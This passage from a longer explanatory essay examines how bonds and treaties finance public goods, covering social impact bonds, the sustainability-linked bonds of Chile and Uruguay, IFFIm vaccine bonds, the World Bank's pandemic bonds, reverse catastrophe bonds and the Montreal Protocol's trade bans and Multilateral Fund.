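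Despite its name, a social impact bond is a set of contracts with no ready market for resale. The parties choose the provider at the start, so a better provider can't buy into the arrangement later. It also differs from an ordinary performance contract in that an investor supplies the cash and takes the risk, because few charities could run a programme for years before being paid.

*A Theory of Social Impact Bonds* (Tortorice, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons why a government would pay investors to fund a programme when it can borrow the money itself. The government may be less optimistic about the programme than the investor, or its politicians may be especially afraid of paying for a failure.

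In the model, a project costs *c* and brings the government a benefit *b* if it succeeds. The government puts the chance of success at *q*, and the investor puts it at *p*. The investor requires a return of *R*. Politicians count each dollar spent without a matching benefit as 1 + φ dollars, where φ measures their fear of being blamed for waste. As Tortorice and colleagues prove, the government can finance the project with ordinary debt only if

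*qb* ≥ *c*(1 + *R*)[1 + φ(1 − *q*)]

A social impact bond can finance it whenever

*pb* > *c*(1 + *R*)

Suppose a project costs $10 million and brings the government $14 million if it works, and investors require a return of 8 percent. If the government believes the chance of success is 60 percent, it expects a benefit of $8.4 million. It would not borrow for the project, because it would owe $10.8 million whether or not the project worked. An investor who believes the chance is 80 percent would accept $13.5 million on success and nothing on failure, because 80 percent of $13.5 million is $10.8 million. The government would also accept, because it expects to pay 60 percent of $13.5 million, or $8.1 million, which is less than its expected benefit.

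Politicians' fear of blame can stop a project even when the government and the investor agree on its chance of success. If that chance is 80 percent, the expected benefit is $11.2 million, which justifies borrowing. But politicians who count each wasted dollar as $1.20 see the expected cost of debt as $11.23 million, so they refuse to borrow. A social impact bond avoids this problem because the government doesn't pay if the project fails. If politicians don't fear blame and the investor is no more optimistic than the government, debt can finance every project that a social impact bond can.

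Investors may have good grounds for optimism. Tortorice and colleagues describe a British bond for finding adoptive families, which Jim Clifford promoted after he and his wife adopted nine children. Local authorities agreed to pay £54,000 per successful adoption. But if the pessimistic government in the example is right, investors have spent $10 million on a project with an expected benefit of $8.4 million. The bond moves the loss from taxpayers to investors but does not make the project worthwhile. Legal, evaluation and intermediary fees add to the cost, especially for small projects.

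The model also shows that social impact bonds can't solve free riding, because *b* counts only the paying government's benefit. In the five-country game, each country got back only $4 billion from every $10 billion it spent, so a government would have no reason to sign a contract that repaid investors in full, even if success were certain. The countries would first have to agree to pay jointly, as Horesh's backers do.

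### What happened to the investors

Brookings' *Global Impact Bonds Database* (2025) counted 259 impact bonds in 40 countries as of May 2025, including 19 development impact bonds. Investors had supplied $524 million upfront, an average of $3.2 million per bond. At that average, the total would cover only about 165 of the bonds, so the full sum is probably higher. The average contract lasts 52 months, and more than half of the bonds serve 500 people or fewer. Government Outcomes Lab (2024), a research centre at the University of Oxford, had already counted 300 bonds in November 2024. Brookings notes that totals vary because some researchers count a project that runs in several towns once, while others count it several times.

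Denver's bond, which paid for services that help homeless people stay in permanent housing, had one of the strongest evaluations. The Urban Institute and the University of Colorado Denver ran a randomized trial from 2016 to 2020 with 724 people, 363 of them in the treatment group. Investors put in $8.6 million. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the city had to repay them only if participants stayed housed for at least a year and spent at least 20 percent fewer days in jail.

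The city paid investors $4.5 million for stable housing and $5.1 million for fewer days in jail, the Pagosa Daily Post reported. The total of $9.6 million included a profit of $1 million, a return of about 2.2 percent a year if the city paid it all after five years. The return was higher if the city paid some of it earlier.

Denver's savings on jail, detox and emergency care offset more than half of the programme's yearly cost per person, by the city's own account. The programme was still a net expense, though it also gave people homes. Investors financed only part of it. Federal and state vouchers paid for the housing, and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, covered some of the services.

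The first social impact bond, at Peterborough Prison in England, used a weaker design. Seventeen investors, mainly charitable trusts and foundations, paid to help men leaving the prison with housing, work and addiction. Evaluators compared these men's reconvictions with those of similar men released from other prisons. The Ministry of Justice would repay investors if reconvictions fell by an average of at least 7.5 percent. Reconvictions fell by 9 percent across two groups of about 1,000 men, and investors got their money back with 3 percent interest a year. The ministry dropped a planned third group because a new national programme would have duplicated the service.

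Investors in social impact bonds sometimes lose money. Goldman Sachs and Bloomberg Philanthropies financed a $9.6 million programme for young people held at New York's Rikers Island jail. They could have received $11.7 million if the programme had sufficiently reduced the days participants later spent in jail. Early results showed no statistically significant effect, so the programme closed and the city repaid nothing.

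The term "social impact bond" has been applied even to a project in South Carolina whose funders were, in effect, donors. The project sent nurses to visit low-income mothers, and J-PAL's *Randomized Evaluation of the Nurse Family Partnership in South Carolina* gives a sample of 5,670 people. According to Social Finance, philanthropic funders committed $17 million and Medicaid about $12 million. The state promised up to $7.5 million for good results, all of which would go back into the programme instead of repaying the funders.

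South Carolina's payments depended on preterm births, child injuries, the spacing of births and the share of clients in low-income areas, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The share of clients in low-income areas measures who received the service, so a provider can meet that target even if the visits achieve nothing. One of the papers J-PAL lists from the trial found that the visits did not affect prenatal care.

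These trials test the programmes more than the bonds that fund them. Denver's trial compared people offered supportive housing with people who were not, but it had no third group that received the same housing through an ordinary city budget. Brookings finds that rigorous evidence is still lacking on whether paying for outcomes works better than traditional funding.

### Interest rates tied to national policy

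The impact bonds for which Brookings had figures together raised about a quarter as much as a single bond from Uruguay. Uruguay's bond is sustainability-linked, meaning the government pays investors more interest if it misses a national target. The government can spend the borrowed money on anything, whereas a green bond restricts the money to environmental projects but usually pays the same interest whatever they achieve.

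In *Environmental policy performance bonds*, Bouzidi and Mainelli (2015) argued for linking the interest on government bonds to climate targets, seven years before any government sold such a bond. They wanted governments to back their climate promises with money. Their example is a hypothetical 15-year German bond issued in 2000, when renewable sources supplied 6 percent of the country's power. The target would rise by one percentage point a year, and Germany would pay no interest as long as it met the target. If renewables had supplied only 10 percent in 2010, when the target was 16 percent, Germany would have paid 6 percent interest that year.

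Germany reached 28 percent by 2014, so Bouzidi and Mainelli conclude that it would have borrowed for 15 years at zero interest, but this overlooks the price of the bond. If investors in 2000 had been sure of Germany's success and wanted 6 percent a year, they would have paid about 42 for a promise of 100 in 2015. Germany would have paid its interest through that discount. It could have borrowed more cheaply only from buyers who valued the bond as insurance, such as wind farm owners who would lose money if the government abandoned its policy.

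Bouzidi and Mainelli also hoped that climate negotiators would judge each other's sincerity by bond prices. Investors who expect a government to miss its target should pay more for the linked bond than for an ordinary one, because a miss would earn them extra interest. The price difference would give a public estimate of the chance of failure.

### Chile's and Uruguay's targets

In March 2022, Chile became the first country to sell a sustainability-linked bond. It borrowed $2 billion until March 2042 at 4.34 percent, which costs $86.8 million a year in interest. According to Chile's Ministry of Finance, the interest rate will rise by 0.125 percentage points from 7 March 2034 for each of two targets that Chile misses. One target is for greenhouse gas emissions and the other is for electricity from wind, sun and other newer renewable sources. Each missed target would cost $2.5 million a year,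 or $20 million over the bond's last eight years.

*Chile's Sustainability-Linked Bonds Report* (2025), from the Ministry of Finance, lists seven of these bonds, worth $8.03 billion in all. The later six replace the electricity target with a target for women to hold 40 percent of board seats at companies that report to the financial regulator. Their step-ups range from 3.75 to 55 basis points per target, and the highest are on bonds that mature in 2034, which leaves investors little time to collect them.

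Uruguay sold $1.5 billion of its sustainability-linked bond in October 2022 and another $700 million a year later. The bond pays 5.75 percent interest, or $126.5 million a year, and matures in 2034. Uruguay's Ministry of Economy and Finance explains in *Uruguay's Sovereign Sustainability-Linked Bond (SSLB) 2026 Annual Report* that the interest rate can fall as well as rise. If Uruguay cuts its emissions per unit of economic output by less than 50 percent from the 1990 level by 2025, it pays 15 basis points more, or $3.3 million a year. If it cuts them by more than 52 percent, it pays 15 basis points less. In between, the rate stays the same. The forest target works similarly. Uruguay pays more if its native forest is smaller in 2025 than in 2012, and less if the forest has grown by more than 3 percent.

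| Target | Latest official result | Yearly cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chile: emissions of 95 million tonnes in 2030, and at most 1,100 million over 2020–2030 | 111.0 million in 2022; 325.4 million over 2020–2022 | $2.5 million on the 2022 bond |
| Chile: 60% of electricity from newer renewables by 2032 | 40.5% in 2024 | $2.5 million on the 2022 bond |
| Uruguay: emissions per unit of output at least 50% below 1990 by 2025 | 48% below in 2024 | $3.3 million |
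| Uruguay: native forest in 2025 at least as large as in 2012 | On target in 2021 | $3.3 million |

Chile seems likely to meet its electricity target. The share of newer renewables grew by 3.7 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2024, and 2.4 points a year would now be enough.

Chile's emissions targets are harder to meet. To stay within the cap of 1,100 million tonnes, Chile would have to average 96.8 million a year from 2023 to 2030, 13 percent less than it emitted in 2022. If emissions fell in a straight line to 95 million in 2030, Chile would hit the annual target but exceed the cap by about 41 million tonnes. Missing either would trigger the step-up. The ministry's June 2025 report had no emissions figures for 2023 or 2024, so investors learn of progress years late.

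Uruguay's result may be almost exactly at its threshold. In 2024, emissions fell by 0.9 percent and the economy grew by 3.3 percent, which raised the reduction from 46 to 48 percent. Another year like that would bring it to about 50 percent. The ministry is due to publish both 2025 results in May 2027.

Because Uruguay's target divides emissions by output, a growing economy can meet it even while emissions rise. A recession makes the target harder to meet and could raise the government's interest bill when tax revenue is already falling. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) verifies that the emissions data meet international quality standards. But UNDP also gave technical and financial support for the government's report, so it isn't wholly independent of the government.

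### Whether a few million dollars can change policy

A missed target would raise the yearly interest on Chile's 2022 bond by less than 3 percent. Because the higher payments start so late, each increase was worth only about $10 million when Chile sold the bond. A finance minister would find it hard to persuade colleagues to close a coal plant early with that sum.

The penalty is also small per tonne of excess emissions. Suppose that missing the emissions target cost Chile 1 percent of the principal on all seven bonds, as it would on the 2022 bond, or about $80 million. If Chile kept emitting 111 million tonnes a year until 2030, it would exceed its cap by about 113 million tonnes, so the penalty would be about 71 cents per excess tonne. Chile's carbon tax, which many economists consider low, started at $5 a tonne.

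Brock and Xepapadeas (2026) show in *Managing the Global Commons* that, in theory and under certain conditions, well-designed linked bonds can achieve the same environmental result as the best possible tax, but only if the payments reflect the value of what nature provides. Chile, however, pays the same amount whether it misses its cap by 1 million tonnes or 100 million, so once the target is out of reach, the bond gives the government no reason to keep trying. Bouzidi and Mainelli's German bond avoids this by charging more for every point of shortfall. Under their formula, a government six points behind its target would pay $120 million a year on a $2 billion bond, 48 times Chile's step-up.

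Small step-ups also weaken the signal that Bouzidi and Mainelli hoped to get from prices. If investors had gone from seeing an even chance that Chile would miss its emissions target to being certain of it, the 2022 bond's price at issue should have risen by about a quarter of a percent. A two-basis-point change in general interest rates would have moved it as much.

Chile's government has changed since the country issued its newest bond in January 2026. Chile borrowed $1.5 billion and committed to protect at least 30 percent of its land by 2030 and to manage at least 10 percent effectively. If it fails, it pays 25 basis points more in interest from 2032, or $3.75 million a year. Bloomberg's *Chile Cools on Climate, Penguins in Risk to Green Credits* (2026) puts the present value of those payments at $13.7 million.

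President José Antonio Kast took office on March 11 and within days halted 43 environmental decrees, some of which would have created national parks around salt flats and lagoons. At the last count before the sale, Chile protected 21.6 percent of its land, and none of it yet met the standard for effective management. In the same week as Bloomberg's report, two mining companies presented expansion plans worth up to $13.4 billion. The plans may not have depended on the decrees, but state revenue equal to 1 percent of their value would be almost ten times the penalty.

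The finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, later said that some of the decrees would survive, and officials approved one that protects Darwin's frog. Quiroz was responding to an outcry from environmental groups, and there is no sign that the step-up influenced the decision.

The timing weakens the incentive further. Chilean presidents serve four-year terms, so Kast's ends in 2030, two years before Chile could owe a higher coupon. Chile sold the January bond about two months before Kast took office and the 2022 bond nine days before an earlier change of president. In both cases, one government received the money, later ones had to meet the targets, and still later ones would pay for failure. This pattern fits Harstad's observation that governments like commitments that constrain their rivals, but the rivals here face hardly any cost themselves.

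### Targets that were already policy

Even if Chile and Uruguay meet their targets, the bonds may have contributed little. Uruguay took its basic targets from its 2017 climate pledge under the Paris Agreement, made five years before the bond. Chile's original framework also supported emissions commitments in its existing pledge, according to the minister's foreword to a later version from Chile's Ministry of Finance. By 2021, Uruguay already had at least as much native forest as in 2012, and the law protected it, so maintaining that area for four more years required little new policy.

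Tying a bond to an existing promise can still be useful. Countries face no fine for missing a Paris pledge, but the bond adds one by raising the interest rate if the target is missed. New York law governs Uruguay's bond, so a future government that regrets the target can't cancel this step-up by changing a law at home. It can still buy back the bonds or pay the step-up, which is small enough that paying would be easy.

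A government that chooses its own target has a reason to choose an easy one, especially if the bond has a step-down, which lowers the coupon when the target is met. Investors who know more about the target than the ministry that set it can protect themselves by demanding a higher coupon at the start. Usually they know less, so issuers commission outside opinions. The rating firm Sustainalytics called Uruguay's target of maintaining its forest "ambitious".

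Easy targets seem to be common across the market, which consists mostly of company bonds. Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainable Debt Global State of the Market 2025* found that only 40 percent of the money raised through sustainability-linked bonds that year, $14 billion, passed its screening of indicators and targets, the highest share the organisation had recorded. A bond can fail the screening for reasons other than an easy target, and a pass doesn't prove that the bond changed anything. But with a share this low, investors who want demanding targets probably can't rely on the label.

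### What reputation adds

The embarrassment of missing a target may matter more than the interest penalty. Kathrin Muehlbronner of the rating agency Moody's told Bloomberg that the biggest impact would probably be reputational, because Chile has such a strong name in the market for sustainable bonds. Almost 40 percent of Chile's debt carries an environmental or social label. If a loss of trust raised the interest rate on $10 billion of new borrowing by a tenth of a percentage point, Chile would pay an extra $10 million a year, four times the annual cost of one step-up on the 2022 bond.

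It is uncertain whether lenders would react that strongly. Most bondholders care about whether a country will repay its debts, and a missed climate target doesn't show that it is unwilling to. Holders of the linked bonds even gain when the country misses its target, so a purely financial investor in Chile's bond has no reason to lobby for lower emissions. By contrast, holders of World Peace Bonds would profit from success and could work toward it, and investors in catastrophe bonds lose money when disaster strikes.

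Demand for the bonds is also weak. Bloomberg reported that worldwide sales of sustainability-linked bonds in 2025 were the lowest since 2020. Slovenia did sell its first in 2025, worth €1.16 billion according to the World Bank's *Labeled Bond Quarterly Newsletter Issue No 12*. If fewer investors want such bonds, Chile has less to lose by disappointing them.

A government could make its promise more convincing by offering a larger penalty. A high step-up would be expensive for a government that privately plans to abandon its target, while one that firmly intends to meet the target expects to pay little extra. Investors could therefore infer something about a government's plans from a step-up of 1 or 2 percentage points, but they can infer little from 12.5 basis points, which almost any government can afford. Even an honest government may hesitate to offer much more than that, because a drought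 or a recession could make it miss the target despite its best efforts.

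## Bonds for vaccines and pandemics

If Chile misses a target, a later government pays slightly more interest. Governments that donate to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) bind their successors much more tightly. They sign contracts to pay fixed sums for up to 20 years, and IFFIm sells bonds backed by those contracts to pay for vaccines now. By the time a new government takes office, IFFIm has often spent the money and owes it to investors.

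IFFIm started in 2006 as a British charity and has no employees. All its grants go to Gavi, a public-private alliance that supplies vaccines to poor countries. Gavi also administers IFFIm, and the World Bank manages its borrowing.

### How a 20-year pledge becomes early money

Suppose a government pledges $50 million a year for 20 years, or $1 billion in all. If the facility can borrow at 4 percent, those payments will repay a loan of about $680 million, with the other $320 million going to interest. Gavi could then in principle have $680 million in the first year instead of $50 million.

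In practice the facility borrows less, to protect its lenders. At the end of 2025, its rules limited net debt to 76.2 percent of what the remaining pledged payments were worth at that time (their present value). In the example, Gavi would get about $518 million at the start and the rest later.

At constant vaccine prices, $680 million buys 32 percent fewer doses than $1 billion spread over 20 years. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the gap would be 17 percent, because the later payments would buy less. Early vaccination can make up for the gap by stopping infections before they spread, or by helping Gavi negotiate lower prices.

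In 2025, for example, the facility advanced $72 million for malaria vaccines. IFFIm (2026) credits early money with helping to secure a price agreement worth about $90 million through 2030, which would let countries vaccinate nearly seven million more children. Five years' interest on $72 million at 4 percent is about $16 million, so the loan was well worth it if it secured the agreement. The loan achieved less if the manufacturer would have cut its price anyway.

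### What donors have paid and still owe

By the end of 2025, eleven governments had pledged $8.4 billion at that date's exchange rates, according to IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*. The United Kingdom pledged $3.5 billion, France $1.6 billion, Norway $0.9 billion and Italy $0.8 billion. Donors had paid $6 billion of the total. The facility had sold $10.3 billion of bonds by then, and it sold another $1 billion in April 2026. It used much of the money raised to repay earlier bonds. Gavi has received $6.6 billion.

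The facility borrows almost as cheaply as its donors. Since 2006 it has paid an average of 0.36 percentage points above SOFR, a US benchmark interest rate, while its donors have paid 0.26 points above it. On a loan of $680 million, the difference is $680,000 a year. The April 2026 bond pays 4 percent for five years, and investors ordered nearly four times the amount on offer.

Donors nearly always pay on time, and IFFIm describes the occasional delays as administrative. According to Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2026), most delays lasted only days, but one payment in 2019 arrived several months late. The facility keeps enough cash to pay its lenders for a year, so a late donor payment does not immediately cause it to miss a bond payment.

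The pledges are legally binding, but they are weaker than government bonds. A donor that refused to pay would breach its contract without defaulting on its own debt, and the other donors would not have to cover the shortfall. Spain's cabinet has to approve its payment every year. Donors may also pay less if countries on a list of 71 fall far behind on debts to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If Pakistan, with a weight of 5 percent, and Kenya, with 1 percent, both did, donors could withhold 6 percent of each payment. No country on the list was that far behind in March 2026.

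Getting governments to sign new pledges is harder than collecting on old ones. The facility recorded no new pledges in 2024 or 2025. Five donors promised $767 million in June 2025, but a year later Fitch Ratings reported that they were still completing the legal and budget procedures. Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026) put the new pledges at about $800 million from six donors by July. It forecasts that the facility will provide $1.34 billion for 2026–2030, compared with $3.3 billion in the previous five years, of which $975 million was for Covid-19 vaccines.

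### More aid, or the same aid sooner

In an independent review, *Evaluation of the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)*, Pearson, Clarke and colleagues (2011) estimated that the facility's benefits were at least 3.5 times its costs. Most of that return comes from the vaccines, and donors would also have earned it by buying the same vaccines directly. Pearson and colleagues therefore call the facility "second best". Donors could have provided the money upfront, but many wanted to keep the commitment off their budgets.

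The evaluators also found that Gavi hadn't really needed the money so early and might have used it better two or three years later, to expand the use of pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines. Spending 20 years of donations in five to seven years also left Gavi with a funding gap afterwards. The facility's contribution is expected to fall after 2025, which is consistent with such a gap, although Covid-19 spending makes the fall look larger. In 2025 donors paid in $516 million and Gavi received only $440 million, because much of the money now repays old bonds.

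*The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) draws on research by Hughes-McLure and Mawdsley, who found that the facility brought money forward but raised no additional aid. Investors lend the money, and taxpayers repay it with interest and fees. Tacheva and colleagues add that claims about lives saved come largely from Gavi and the facility, with little independent checking.

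The investors add no aid themselves, but the contracts might increase it. A government can lower its target for foreign aid, but it can't cancel payments that an earlier government signed for. Britain's first pledge, of £1.38 billion over 20 years from 2006, committed every government since. If one of them would otherwise have cut that money, the contract raised more aid than an ordinary promise would have. But donors can reduce their direct grants to Gavi by the amount they pledge to the facility, and nobody can observe what they would have given without it.

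### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors to cover a disaster that may never happen. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection against a hurricane for three years. Investors pay $100 million to a company set up for the purpose, which keeps it in safe securities. They receive the interest on those securities, plus a premium of, say, 7 percent a year from the insurer. If no qualifying hurricane strikes, they get their $100 million back. If one does, the money goes to the insurer to pay claims.

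If the chance of such a hurricane is 3 percent a year, the insurer pays $7 million a year for protection against an average loss of $3 million a year. It may still want the bond, because raising $100 million after a hurricane could be much harder than paying $7 million a year.

The trigger can be the insurer's actual losses or a measurement such as wind speed. A measurement is quicker to verify and harder to dispute, but a storm can do great damage without reaching the threshold. The insurer then gets nothing, a danger known as basis risk.

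### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in West Africa, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. World Bank president Jim Yong Kim said in the bank's *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016) that the system would get money and experts to outbreaks "before they spin out of control".

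In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, which worked like insurance policies with reinsurers. Donors paid the premiums, and the poorest countries would receive any payout as grants. The Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes two classes of cover. The interest rates in the table come from AXA IM's *Pandemic bonds*. Libor was then the benchmark rate for loans between banks.

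| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola, Marburg, Lassa, Rift Valley and Crimean-Congo fevers |
| Bonds and swaps | $225 million + $50 million | $95 million + $55 million |
| Yearly interest on bonds | Libor + 6.5% | Libor + 11.1% |
| Share available for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Maximum payout for a coronavirus | $45.8 million | $150 million |

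Even the worst coronavirus pandemic could trigger a payout of only $195.8 million, or 46 percent of the total cover, because most of class A covered only flu.

For a coronavirus payout, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. There had to be at least 250 cases, with laboratories confirming more than a fifth of them, and 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank. Two or more countries had to have at least 20 deaths each. Cases in the eligible countries also had to be growing exponentially. AIR Worldwide, an American risk-modelling firm, checked the conditions using World Health Organization (WHO) data.

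| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China reports the outbreak, which starts the 12-week wait |
| 11 March 2020 | WHO declares a pandemic |
| 23 March | The 12-week wait ends |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 16 April | AIR Worldwide reports that all conditions have been met |
| 27 April | Donors allocate $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has been transferred |

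### Why the money came late

*Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) reports that Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, blames the investors' interests. In her view, the triggers "had to be late" and complex to make a payout less likely. Delay makes an epidemic more expensive to fight. Tacheva and colleagues cite WHO estimates that an effective Ebola response in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

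The Bank replies that it chose the triggers with WHO, using historical data, and that the payout came early for the countries it was meant to help. When the conditions were met, the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 percent of the world total. But that percentage implies a world total of about 750,000, which fits the count for 31 March, almost four weeks before the donors allocated the money. By 24 April these countries had reported 35,195 cases, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). That is more than seven times as many, and countries with few tests probably missed many more cases.

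The basis risk was even clearer in an earlier Ebola outbreak. From 2018 the virus killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because no second country had 20 deaths. The facility also had a separate fund of donor cash, which a committee could release within days. This fund paid out $61.4 million for the outbreak and a smaller one before it.

### Who gained from the pandemic bonds

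Bondholders lost $132.5 million of principal to Covid-19, and reinsurers paid the other $63.3 million of the payout. Alloway reports that bondholders had received $96 million in interest by then. Class A holders probably still made money, because they lost only $37.5 million, while three years of interest at 6.5 percent on $225 million is about $44 million, not counting Libor.

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the $195.8 million payout, but they gained only because the pandemic began before the cover expired, with about six months left. If it had begun a year later, they would have paid the same premiums and received no payout. Putting the $107.2 million into the cash pot instead would have left less money for Covid-19, but all of it could have gone out in January 2020, and anything unspent would have remained for the next outbreak.

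Jonas argues that a government able to borrow should do so before it buys insurance, especially since the Bank already had billions in emergency funds. The economist Lawrence Summers thought the sums too small to matter and compared the scheme to "me insuring my toaster". The Bank later planned $160 billion of Covid-19 spending, about 800 times the payout.

Munich Re and Swiss Re, the reinsurers that helped design the bonds, defend the idea. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re told Alloway that the premiums reflected the risk of a new product, and Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re still favours money arranged in advance under fixed rules. Fixed rules spare donors an argument during a crisis, but a second bond issue would probably cost more. Investors like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes, but a pandemic can cause a crash. The Bank did not renew the cover when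 it expired in July 2020.

### Whether either bond pays for prevention

Vaccine bonds bring forward money that donors have already promised. A pandemic bond is a form of insurance that may pay out after a disaster. The donor in the earlier example could use its $50 million a year for either. Vaccine bonds would provide up to $680 million once, whether or not a disaster occurred. At the price donors paid for the pandemic facility, about 8.4 percent of the cover each year, the same $50 million a year would buy about $595 million of insurance for as long as the payments continued. Vaccine bonds cost much less because their investors bear little risk.

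Vaccine bonds pay for prevention, at least of diseases for which vaccines exist. The facility has also provided $316 million for research on vaccines against new epidemics. But donors owe their payments whether or not vaccination succeeds, so the bonds give them no extra reason to choose the most effective programmes. The bonds also do nothing to make a free-riding country sign a pledge.

The pandemic bonds paid only for responding to outbreaks. The World Bank confirms that countries could not use the money for preparedness, and that an affected country's neighbours got nothing until the outbreak reached them. A country that kept the virus out would therefore have received no money.

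Insurance can encourage prevention if safer customers pay less, as when a factory gets a discount for installing sprinklers. Proposals for AI developers to issue catastrophe bonds rely on this effect. The pandemic bonds could not encourage prevention this way because donors paid the premiums, so a poor country saved nothing by improving its laboratories.

### Reverse catastrophe bonds

Kelly (2026), in *Reverse Catastrophe Bonds for Pandemic Preparedness*, proposes that private suppliers build and maintain stockpiles of medical goods at their own expense, and that the government agree in advance to buy them at a set premium if a disaster occurs. The government would pay nothing in normal years and a large sum in a disaster, whereas with ordinary catastrophe insurance it pays every year and collects after a disaster.

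The contract suits the voters whom Healy and Malhotra studied, who rewarded presidents for relief but not for preparedness. It would also give suppliers a reason to stockpile goods despite laws and social norms against raising prices in an emergency. Unlike an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that meets set requirements, the contract would not fix the type or quantity of goods beforehand, so suppliers would have to predict what a disaster will require. *How to make industry prepare for pandemics* argues that such predictions are hard and that a single body of government experts may not be the best judge.

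The premium would have to be large. Suppose a supplier spends $10 million on masks and another $1 million a year to store and replace them, and wants an 8 percent return. If the chance of a pandemic is 5 percent a year, the supplier would have to sell the masks for $46 million when one occurs to earn that return. That would cost the government an average of $2.3 million a year, compared with $1.8 million if it borrowed at 3 percent and stored the masks itself. The contract is therefore worth the extra cost only if suppliers choose better goods or if the government would otherwise stockpile too little.

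Suppliers would also have to trust the government to pay. In a pandemic, a minister would owe $46 million for masks that cost $10 million, and would be under pressure to renegotiate the price or seize the masks. Setting the money aside beforehand would reassure suppliers, but it would require the unpopular spending that the contract is meant to avoid. A binding contract like those behind the vaccine bonds might be enough, if courts would enforce it during an emergency.

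To protect the government, inspectors would also have to check that the masks existed and still worked, and the contract would have to stop suppliers from selling to a higher bidder when an outbreak began. A slow trigger would leave the masks in a warehouse for the first few months, repeating the failure of the pandemic bonds. Even with a fast trigger, the contracts would pay for preparedness but do little to stop a new virus from emerging.

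## Money and penalties in the Montreal and Kyoto protocols

Vaccine bonds commit only the governments that choose to pledge. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, pays poorer countries to take part and restricts trade with countries that stay out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, relied on a penalty that applied only to members, so Canada escaped it by leaving.

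The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the layer. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so each country's use endangers everybody.

### How the Montreal Protocol cut CFCs

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each chemical a member may produce and consume, and the limits fall over time. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all purposes by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Developing countries first had a grace period in which they could use more, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

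An amendment that adds new chemicals to the Montreal Protocol needs ratification, but an "adjustment" that tightens the limits on a chemical already listed takes effect automatically. A legislature that approved the treaty in 1988 therefore accepted some later cuts in advance. The rules allow members to vote when they cannot agree, but they had never done so up to July 2026.

Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 also limits HFCs. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

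The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Its anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment* (2026), adds that almost all members met their first HFC targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to the treaty.

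Countries report their own figures, but scientists can check them by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. A similar gap between reports and measurements remains for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories release while making other chemicals. In November 2026 members asked for more analysis of the gap, but could not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

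### Trade bans against outsiders and offenders

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol has required every member to ban imports of CFCs from non-members since 1990. The original text also barred developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993, and provided for bans on products that contained them. Brack explains in a study of these rules that a non-member could trade freely if it proved it was meeting the same limits.

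The bans were meant to persuade countries to join and to stop manufacturers from moving to countries without limits. Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more. The second aim makes the threat easier to believe, because a member that bans imports from outsiders protects its own manufacturers. Carrying out the threat therefore harms it less than, say, giving up its own ozone protection in retaliation. Every country has since joined the original treaty, so the CFC ban no longer applies to anyone. The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the Kigali Amendment starts only in 2033.

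Members can also suspend trade with a member that breaks its limits. In November 2025, they suspended all trade in HCFCs with a member, North Korea, for the first time. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* gives the figures in tonnes weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone. North Korea had promised to produce no HCFCs in 2023 but made 24.77 tonnes. In 2024 it made 21.61 tonnes against a limit of 17.9, and consumed 51.43 against a limit of 50.7. It had also ignored repeated requests for an explanation and a new plan. An earlier decision, *Decision XXVI/15*, records $22.9 million in approved grants to help it comply.

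The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so North Korea must have imported about 30 tonnes net in 2024, or 58 percent of its consumption. If exporters obey the suspension, the country's consumption will fall far below its limit whether or not its government cooperates, but its factories could still produce more than the treaty allows.

### The Multilateral Fund

Developing countries had contributed little to the damage and wanted affordable refrigerators, so in 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying, known as the incremental cost. If a factory spends $3 million on equipment for a new refrigerant but would have spent $1 million anyway to replace worn-out machines, its incremental cost is $2 million. The fund also pays to close chemical plants, train customs officers and run national ozone offices.

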